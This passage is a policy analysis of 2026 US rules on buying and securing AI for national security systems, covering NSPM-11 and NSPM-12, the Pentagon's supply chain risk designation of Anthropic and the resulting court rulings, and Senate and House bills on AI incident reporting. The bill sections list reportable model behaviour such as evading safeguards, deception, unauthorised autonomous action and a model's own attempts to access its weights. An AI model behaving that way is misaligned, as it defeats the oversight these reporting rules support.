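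Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with all CNSS directives and standards. NIST's standards are the minimum for these systems unless CNSS decides otherwise, so NIST still has some influence over the requirements.

The NSA director, as National Manager for these systems, advises CNSS, sets minimum cryptography requirements, runs a centre that evaluates and certifies security, and can issue emergency directives. NSPM-12 also required CNSS to decide which of the NSA's standing directives to keep and to adopt those as its own. The director will therefore usually need the committee's support for a permanent rule outside cryptography, including one on protecting AI.

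CNSS Policy 15, on encryption, shows how a technical standard comes to bind a seller:

1. NIST publishes an algorithm for general use. In August 2024 it issued a standard for ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way for two computers to agree on a secret key, in three strengths.
2. The NSA selects what is strong enough for national security systems. Its CNSA 2.0 list accepts only the strongest version, ML-KEM-1024.
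3. CNSS Policy 15 makes the NSA's choice the rule for those systems, and NSPM-12 confirms the policy as their commercial cryptographic standard.
4. An agency that buys equipment for such a system puts the requirement into its solicitation and contract.
5. The seller signs the contract and becomes bound.

This policy would determine the encryption that protects an AI vendor's model on a classified network. It would not apply to copies of the same weights on the vendor's research cluster unless that cluster was part of a national security system.

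AI security practices could follow the same path, although compliance would be harder to check. An assessor can readily establish whether a product supports ML-KEM-1024, but would have to judge whether a laboratory had done enough to stop an employee from stealing weights. Rules on hosted models would fit naturally in CNSS Policy 32, which covers cloud security. The committee had until September 10 to identify the revisions that policy needs.

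The Director of National Intelligence can set separate requirements for intelligence agencies' systems through intelligence community directives. Under Directive 503, a senior official must accept a system's security risk before it goes into use. That official can withhold approval until the vendor supplies more evidence about its model. Even if the contract does not require this evidence, a vendor that wants its product used has a strong reason to provide it.

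Under NSPM-12, the NSA director sends an emergency directive to the head of an agency, even when it covers a system that a company operates for that agency. The agency must then make the company comply. If the contract does not oblige the company to follow such directives, the agency may have to negotiate or pay for the change. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) therefore overstates how directly these rules bind companies when it warns that a directive can "flow directly to a contractor" without the company's consent.

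The same gap affects reports of theft. NSPM-12 calls for new standards on reporting incidents that "occur on or impact" national security systems. If someone stole weights from a developer's research cluster, the theft might affect a classified system running the same model, because the thief could study the weights to find ways to attack the system. But the duty to report falls on agencies, which can report the theft only if the developer tells them about it.

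NSPM-11 relies on voluntary partnerships to secure developers' own facilities. It gave the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director until October 3 to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure leading AI technology. The government can share intelligence about threats and help vet staff and protect data centres. The partnerships also cover malicious distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. The NSA's AI Security Center, which the NSA now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center on its website, is supposed to run the NSA's part of this work.

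A voluntary programme fits the administration's wider approach. On September 29 the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The programme could protect research clusters that no purchasing clause covers, but a company with poor security can decline the help.

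### Who may change or switch off a system

The first of the memorandum's two contract provisions requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

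It is unclear whether government approval matters only for modifications or for every action on the list. The White House's *Fact Sheet* also applies it to disabling and degrading, and Nguyen reads the provision the same way. This reading is more sensible because a vendor should be able to shut down a dangerously faulty system if the government agrees.

The word "capability" makes the requirement stricter, because a vendor that runs a model on its own servers is able to switch it off even if it has promised not to. To comply literally, an agency would need a copy of the model that runs in a facility the vendor cannot control. This is easy with downloadable open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer would have to place the weights in that facility, which would create another copy to protect and could make it harder for the developer to notice misuse. Agencies may often settle for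 a promise from the vendor and a second vendor as a backup.

NSPM-11's rule on modifications is potentially the strongest disclosure rule in any of these instruments. Suppose a vendor wants to replace a model on a military system with one that is much better at finding software flaws and has equally strong safeguards. GSA's clause for large language models would probably not require the seven-day notice, because nothing has become weaker. Under a clause that followed NSPM-11, the vendor would need approval first, because replacing the model is a material modification whether it makes the system better or worse. The agency could withhold approval until it had seen the new model's cyber test results.

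But the agency would have to write that demand into the contract or make it when the vendor asked for approval. The memorandum does not specify what the government must know about a change, and a vendor could try to satisfy a vague clause with a one-line notice. The rule also applies only to systems that personnel depend on, so the vendor could choose not to disclose a more dangerous model it had not supplied.

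Prior approval also has drawbacks. A vendor that finds attackers can hijack its model will want to install a fix within hours, so the clause should approve urgent security repairs in advance. Slow approvals would also conflict with the memorandum's requirement that agencies make the newest models available "without delay". Because commercial vendors customarily update hosted models without asking each customer, a contracting officer who buys on commercial terms may need a waiver to include the clause.

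### Ending contracts over a pattern of conduct

The second provision requires the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to direct the termination, as far as the law allows, of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor, so a firm that builds another company's model into its product could lose its own contract because of the developer's behaviour.

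It is hard to tell which conduct counts, because the policies are mostly instructions to agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the targets as companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes them in much the same way. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that interpretation plausible, but the provision does not mention usage limits. An official could also apply it to a company that kept altering a model without approval, or perhaps to one that repeatedly obstructed tests, since the policies call for rigorous testing. The provision sets no minimum number of incidents and does not require a warning.

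The memorandum allows termination "for default or for convenience". To terminate for default, the government must show that the contractor failed to meet its obligations, and it can usually charge the contractor for the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It can terminate for convenience without a breach, but it generally pays for completed work and the reasonable costs of stopping. A company that has kept to its contract but angered officials should face only termination for convenience, because the president cannot turn lawful conduct into a default by memorandum.

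Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year when they need a company for national security. They must report each exception in writing to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days, and they may not delegate that report. The permitted reasons include testing and the sharing of threat intelligence. An agency could therefore keep an evaluation agreement with a developer after it stopped buying the developer's products, which would be wise if that developer had one of the most dangerous models.

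### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

NSM-11 replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, which President Biden signed on October 24 of that year. NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute at NIST, now called CAISI, the main government contact for developers willing to have frontier models tested before and after public release. The institute was to lead unclassified tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, chemical weapons and autonomous behaviour. The Energy Department led on nuclear risks, and other agencies were to offer classified tests in their own fields.

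Nguyen writes that the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance "a term of the contract". This is broadly right, although security agencies already had a role in classified testing in 2024, and NSM-25 left every agency free to evaluate systems for its own use. The bigger change is in which models and dangers the government chose to examine. NSM-25 covered frontier models whether or not an agency meant to buy them, and it listed the dangers to test for. NSPM-11 concerns systems that agencies adopt, and its public text does not call for tests of biological or chemical capability. The executive order of June 2 does not call for them either, since its test covers only cyberattack.

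The government may now be able to learn more about the models it buys, though, because a vendor that has agreed to testing in a contract must allow it. Under NSM-25, testing was voluntary. CAISI also continues its own voluntary tests, but it no longer has NSM-25's instruction making it the main point of contact.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thinks Trump discarded too much. Its statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSM-25 came with a framework for agencies that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 provides no replacement. EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also extend to noncitizens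 in the United States.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the second Council on Foreign Relations assessment, sees "more continuity than change". Both memoranda keep humans responsible for military AI, and he thinks people in both parties support that principle. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise finds that NSPM-11 keeps the earlier language on accountability and civil liberties but drops several layers of review before deployment.

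Horowitz has the better case on principles, but EPIC has the better case on procedures, which matter more for vendors. A commander who will answer for a model's mistakes has good reason to ask how it performed in tests, but may be too busy to ask unless a rule requires it. The governance policy could restore some of the lost requirements if CNSS and OMB follow M-25-21 closely.

Horowitz also questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and he wants Congress to monitor its implementation. Nguyen would go further and put the main assurance rules and funding for independent evaluation into law. That would also make the rules harder for the next president to rescind.

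### What had appeared by December 2026

As of early December 2026, officials appear not to have published the governance policy or the baseline security practices. The same is true of the revised directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 also required by September 3. That revision was still pending on July 24, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions.

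The governance policy is the clearest case of a possible missed deadline, because CNSS and OMB had to issue it by September 3. They may have issued it without publishing it, since NSPM-11 does not require publication and CNSS also shares material on classified networks. CNSS also had until September 10 to review all its existing policies, directives and instructions under NSPM-12.

By October 3, officials only had to prepare the security practices and submit the test methods for White House review, and the review has no deadline. Officials may classify the test methods and must classify the annex, so both could exist without the public knowing.

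Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Without published test methods, a contracting officer on an unclassified purchase can copy the definitions of "reliable" and "robust" into a contract but has to decide how to measure reliability and robustness. The rule against disabling or altering a system does not depend on any of the missing documents, so agencies have been able to negotiate clauses on it since June.

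## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

When President Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026, the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over contract terms. Anthropic had refused a term that the department wanted in every AI contract, and the department responded by excluding the company from defence work. The term concerned how the department could use the model, not what Anthropic had to disclose or how it had to protect its weights. But officials could try to use the same sanction against a developer that refused a disclosure duty or a security standard.

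### The demand and the refusal

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the largely undisputed facts.

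In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. GSA's first draft of its AI clause contained similar wording.

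Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That part of the argument was a form of capability disclosure, since Anthropic was using its own training and test results to tell the buyer what the model could not safely do.

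Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

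### The designation of March 2026

On February 27 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all defence systems within 180 days. The government had never used the label against an American company before, according to Quartz (2026).

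Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted terms stricter than the law, had sought an "approval role" in operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned one military use of Claude. He later said the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

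Negotiations continued even so. On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### The two supply chain statutes

Hegseth used two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage through their suppliers. The second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the executive branch.

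| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Declining to renew a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The Defense Secretary | The head of any executive agency | The agency that holds the contract |
| Purchases covered | National security systems and information technology bought for them | Information technology more widely | That contract |
| Risk required | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product | None |
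| Findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same | None |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can delay in urgent cases | Whatever the contract provides |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on subcontracts | The company can lose them too | The company can lose them too | None |

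Both laws require officials to consult or make recommendations before the agency head acts. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* (section 4713) requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer. The Defense Department's rules for section 3252 also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

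Neither law lets the Secretary bar contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated business. The government conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no statutory basis. Its lawyers also said that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could also use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

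An agency that dislikes a seller's terms needs neither statute to let the contract expire, terminate it for convenience or buy from a competitor. The seller can then bid for other work, and other contractors can still build its model into their products. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government argued that these ordinary powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The California court answered that purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. But those restrictions would have solved only part of the problem, because they exempt off-the-shelf products and apply only after the government begins proceedings against the company. Instructing contractors not to use Claude on particular systems would have been closer to what the department needed, and its own lawyers said it could do so without the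 designation.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because challenges under the statutes go to different courts. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in a federal district court in California. A company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

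Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led to the same measures even if the company had said nothing in public. Lin rejected this, partly because Michael's memo cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. She also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because officials had not shown that there was an emergency.

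Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert sabotage when it wrote section 3252, and that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also broken its procedures. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

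The technical evidence favoured Anthropic too. The company's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud companies test before use. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many other technology vendors could do the same.

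Anthropic lost its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. Lin also said the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. On September 25, a panel ruled two to one for the department.

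Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also held that Hegseth had not exceeded the limits set by the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

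The rulings reached opposite results but do not formally conflict on the statutes, because each concerns a different one. The government had itself told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex (2026), *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*). Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" but section 4713 refers to "any person", so under section 4713 the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

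The majority reasonably worries that tests before deployment might miss a hidden behaviour. But the government conceded in California that this is true of every developer's models. Anthropic differed in that officials did not trust it. If distrust is enough to satisfy the statute, the statute does little to restrain an official who falls out with a supplier.

Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different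 threats.

The argument about notice may be Anthropic's best chance. In August another D.C. Circuit decision, *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, held that the department should have given Hesai notice and an opportunity to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take Anthropic's case. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

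For now, section 4713 lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The California ruling went against the section 3252 designation and most of the civilian agencies that had cut off Claude on the president's orders. Those agencies are free to buy it again.

### How the department replaced Claude

In May, the department announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational purposes", according to GovWin, so the department obtained from these companies broadly what Anthropic had refused. GovWin mentions no duty to disclose capabilities or protect model weights.

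On September 10, about six months after the removal order, Michael said that roughly 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because any developer can fall behind.

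### The case against a supplier's veto

The department's main argument is that if a supplier adds its own limits on military use, a private company decides which lawful operations can go ahead. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, and the law already limits what they may do. Commanders might have to interpret a usage policy in the middle of a conflict, or call the company for an exception. Other suppliers could add different limits, and a commander using several models would have to follow all of them. The argument does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur.

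Anthropic answered that it had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case and that it accepted that the department makes military decisions. It also had no technical way to enforce its policy. That answer is only partly convincing, because the department should keep the contracts it signs, so a written limit would restrict lawful operations even if Anthropic could not block them.

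The department has good reason to refuse such terms and buy elsewhere. Excluding the company from other contractors' defence work for the same reason is much harder to justify, because a usage limit in one contract does not give the supplier a veto over systems that run on other models. Buying from several suppliers also weakens any one company's veto, as Michael's remarks suggest, and the department can do that without finding that one of them is dangerous.

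### Exclusion as a sanction for disclosure and security terms

The department had obligated only about $2 million under its 2025 prototype agreement with Anthropic, so losing that contract would hardly have mattered to the company. Exclusion could have cost it far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. The company had an incentive to estimate high, and the courts had blocked some of the measures before the estimate could be tested. Still, most of the threatened loss came from other customers, so the government has much more influence than its own spending would suggest.

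Even so, Anthropic did not accept the term. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have compelled the company to supply Claude, but did not follow through. Excluding a company punishes it for refusing but does not get the department what it asked for. If a developer refused to hand over its cyber test results, the department could stop buying the model, but it would still not have the results.

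It is less clear whether the department could exclude a developer for that refusal. An open refusal to disclose is not sabotage under Lin's reading of section 3252, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, officials could argue that secrecy about a model gives them reason to fear hidden functions. The computer industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and adds to contractors' uncertainty.

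Section 4713 offers a firmer basis for enforcing security standards. It lets agencies exclude a seller that fails qualification requirements set to reduce supply chain risk, according to PocketLaw's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. An agency could set a requirement for protecting model weights and exclude developers that did not meet it, and those developers would know what to fix. Anthropic had no such guidance, because it had already passed the department's checks. The department had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was authorised for the most sensitive unclassified work.

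The dispute could also make developers less candid. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's questions about a military use of Claude as a reason to distrust the company. Another developer might then keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, or about its doubts that the model is suitable for an operation. Thirty-eight people who work in AI warned in a brief to the California court that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment.

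These are predictions from people who supported Anthropic, and the California ruling identifies no developer that withheld test results out of fear. In spring 2026, while the dispute was in court, Anthropic itself briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. But Anthropic had commercial reasons to repair the relationship, and a smaller developer with less to offer might have been more cautious.

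The defence cybersecurity rules deal with a similar problem by barring officials from treating an incident report, by itself, as proof of poor security. The government could give developers the same protection when they report a model's dangerous abilities or unreliability in good faith. This protection would work best in a statute or regulation, because a contracting officer probably cannot waive the Secretary's power to exclude a supplier by contract.

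## Bills that would make capability and incident reports a contract duty

No federal purchasing rule in force expressly requires developers to tell the government when their models become more dangerous, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave companies a reason to volunteer less information. Members of Congress proposed several remedies in 2026, but none had become law by December 8. The boldest proposal would treat a large increase in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as an incident that a defence contractor must report within a week.

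### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The 18-page bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue regulations on what large AI contractors must report (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It also provides for voluntary guidance.

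The regulations would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to report, among other things:

- their security policies and practices for their models;
- who has access to the model weights and to training;
- suspected material incidents that affect the technology's security, integrity or availability;
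- any unauthorised access to data or models, and any theft or sabotage;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without being prompted or behaved in other "concerning" ways.

The company would have to certify at least once every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

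The question about access to weights goes further than any purchasing rule now in force. An agency that knew how many people could copy a model, and from which systems, could judge the risk of insider theft much better than one with only a general promise of good security. Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon needs this "visibility" because adversaries are trying to steal American technology.

The bill is weaker on capability. It mostly covers misbehaviour, such as evading a safeguard. Writing working attack code whenever a vetted user asks for it would not count as misbehaviour, and Vincent's account does not mention cyber or biology test results. The Secretary could ask for these results in the regulations, because the list of subjects is open-ended, but could also leave them out to keep the rule light.

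Requiring a certificate every 90 days is demanding by the standards of defence contracting, since CMMC requires an affirmation only once a year. That may still be too slow for AI, since Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 came only weeks apart. The certificates would be more useful to the government as evidence in a False Claims Act case, because a company official who signed a false one could not easily claim later to have overlooked the subject.

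The $100 million threshold needs a definition. Each of the four prototype agreements of 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department initially committed only about $2 million to each. All four companies were therefore above the threshold from the day they signed if it refers to ceilings, but far below it if it refers to money committed.

### S. 4656 and its definition of an incident

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed the executive order on classified testing. The bill, S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Armed Services Committee. Section 5 would require the Secretary to include a reporting clause in contracts with frontier model suppliers.

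A "covered contract" is any contract, order "or other agreement" to develop, train, fine-tune, evaluate, host, integrate or provide AI for the department's use. The bill sets no minimum value, and its wording is broad enough to cover other transaction agreements. A "covered contractor" is an entity that "develops or provides" a frontier model to the department under such a contract. That would include a cloud company or reseller that provides someone else's model. A developer that sells only through a reseller may not be covered, because it has no contract with the department and the bill contains no flow-down requirement.

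The Secretary would decide which models count as frontier models, and could designate those with "significant national security relevance" because of their scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The Secretary would have to consult the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and, as appropriate, the Commerce Secretary. The bill has no deadline for the first designation, so a Secretary who disliked the law could designate no models, and the contract clause would then apply to no one.

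Seven kinds of event count as a "covered incident".

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information or systems, including through insiders | 72 hours |
| A supply chain compromise that could affect the model provided to the department | 72 hours |
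| Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, safety filters, monitoring or similar components | 72 hours |
| A material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Materially concerning model behaviour that the contractor has not already disclosed to the department | 7 days |
| Any other incident for which the Secretary decides that timely notice is necessary | None stated |

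S. 4656 comes closest to a true capability-disclosure rule because of the provision in the sixth row. The bill's examples of concerning behaviour include "materially increased capability for cyber offense", capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, deception, unauthorised autonomous action and automated research towards more powerful AI. By contrast, GSA's clause probably doesn't require notice of a rise in capability alone.

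The clause would also cover incidents relating to products the department doesn't buy. It would apply to any model or system "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided by the contractor", including models that exist only inside the company. In 2026, unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the companies chose when to tell the government. If the clause had bound them, they would have had a strong reason to treat those results as evidence of increased cyber capability and report them within seven days.

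The bill does not define "materially increased". Astra solved more than twice as many problems as its predecessor on Irregular's test of real attacks, and most people would call that material. A much smaller gain, or a higher score that resulted from more computing time, would be harder to classify. The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to issue guidance with examples and would have to update it as capabilities changed. Even if no example applied, a contractor would have to report behaviour that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

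Companies could often avoid the incident process by disclosing more in advance, because behaviour that the department already knows about is not a covered incident. A developer would therefore benefit from sending the department its full test results before each release. The guidance should specify whether publishing a system card counts as informing the department, since officials may not read a 200-page document that the company did not send them.

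### What the report would contain and who would read it

The required contents of the report suit a break-in better than a rise in capability. A contractor would have to describe the incident, give its dates, identify the affected model, explain the suspected means of compromise, assess the effect on the department and list its countermeasures. The list omits test scores, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards during testing. Officials would need those details to interpret a claim that a model had improved. The Secretary could add them, because he may require other information he considers appropriate.

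The deadline for reporting some vulnerabilities is unclear. A company would have 72 hours to report credible evidence of a material vulnerability related to theft of the weights, but seven days to report a material vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model. A flaw in the system that stores the weights could fit both descriptions. A careful company would report it within 72 hours, and the committee could remove the overlap with a small amendment.

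The contractor would send its first report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Emil Michael, who holds that post, negotiated with Anthropic and cited its questions about a military use of Claude as a reason to distrust the company. Developers might reasonably prefer to report to an official who is not also negotiating with them. The report would then go to the contracting officer, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the CIO, the under secretary for acquisition, the NSA's AI Security Center and the head of Cyber Command. The Secretary could add other agencies.

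That list includes the people who would need to respond to a stolen model, but not CAISI or any agency that specialises in biological threats. It also leaves out the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior Pentagon officials that the 2026 defence law created. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, that committee will develop the department's policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks.

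The Secretary would also have to notify the two armed services committees within seven days of receiving an initial report. The bill mistakenly cites the subsection on guidance when it refers to these reports, but the meaning is clear enough.

### Deadlines and sanctions in S. 4656

Contracts signed 30 days or more after enactment would have to include the clause, and all older ones would need it by day 90. The guidance is also due on day 90, so some companies would sign the clause up to two months before they could read the department's examples. The DFARS amendment is not due until day 180, so officials would probably need a class deviation to meet the earlier dates.

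Adding the clause to older contracts could be difficult. S. 4656 instructs the Secretary but does not expressly change existing contracts, and the standard terms for commercial purchases allow changes only if both parties agree. A company could ask for something in return for agreeing, or wait until its contract ended.

The Senate text contains no penalty for failing to report, so the department would have to use its ordinary remedies, such as ending the contract, declining to renew it or recording poor performance. Damages would be hard to prove because the government would have to show what it lost by learning about a capability late. Failing to report might not by itself violate the False Claims Act, although a knowingly false statement made to obtain payment could.

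Under 10 U.S.C. 3452, newer laws on defence purchasing generally do not apply to commercial products and services unless they provide for civil or criminal penalties or expressly override that exemption. The under secretary for acquisition can also decide in writing to apply them. S. 4656 has no penalties and does not mention the exemption. Since a model on general sale may be a commercial product, the department could end up exempting the purchases that Gillibrand wants to cover. Adding a sentence to the bill that expressly overrides the exemption would prevent this.

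Much of S. 4656 concerns what the department may do with AI, which makes the bill harder to pass. It would ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons, restrict its use to analyse people in the United States, and prohibit autonomous weapons with some exceptions. A senior official would have to approve each high-consequence use after realistic testing and documentation of the system's "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions". Officials would have to get some of that documentation from the developer, so the approval rule would also make developers disclose information. But the bill would also write into law limits close to those the department refused to accept from Anthropic. The October bill, as Vincent describes it, keeps the reporting duties and mentions no such limits.

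### The House plan for AI incident reports

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure included in it is more likely to become law than one in a separate bill. In May 2026 the cyber subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in section 1501 of its text for the fiscal year 2027 bill. The programme would become permanent law as a new section 2224b of title 10.

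One designated official would receive the reports, look for recurring problems and issue alerts. The official would decide whether each case needed a response from a local unit, a single programme or the whole department. Cases in the most serious category would require a written plan to fix the problem, and staff would have to confirm that any mitigations in the plan were in place before continuing to use the system.

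The text defines a covered incident as an event in which an AI system:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance or reliability in realistic conditions;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last category, covered vulnerabilities, includes near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a fault. A covered vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or a systemic problem that could, for example, compromise the system or cause unauthorised behaviour.

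These definitions cover systems that fail, so they would exclude a model that became expert at breaking into networks but did so only when authorised staff asked. They would probably also exclude the theft of model weights from a developer's research cluster, because the programme covers events within the Defense Department in which an AI system does something wrong.

It is also unclear whether contractors would have to report. The Secretary must "require prompt reporting", but the text does not specify who must report or by what deadline. Contractors and subcontractors at any tier "may" report through a protected channel, and the department could make such reporting mandatory by contract. Either way, the programme must include a way to obtain relevant logs, system data and model information.

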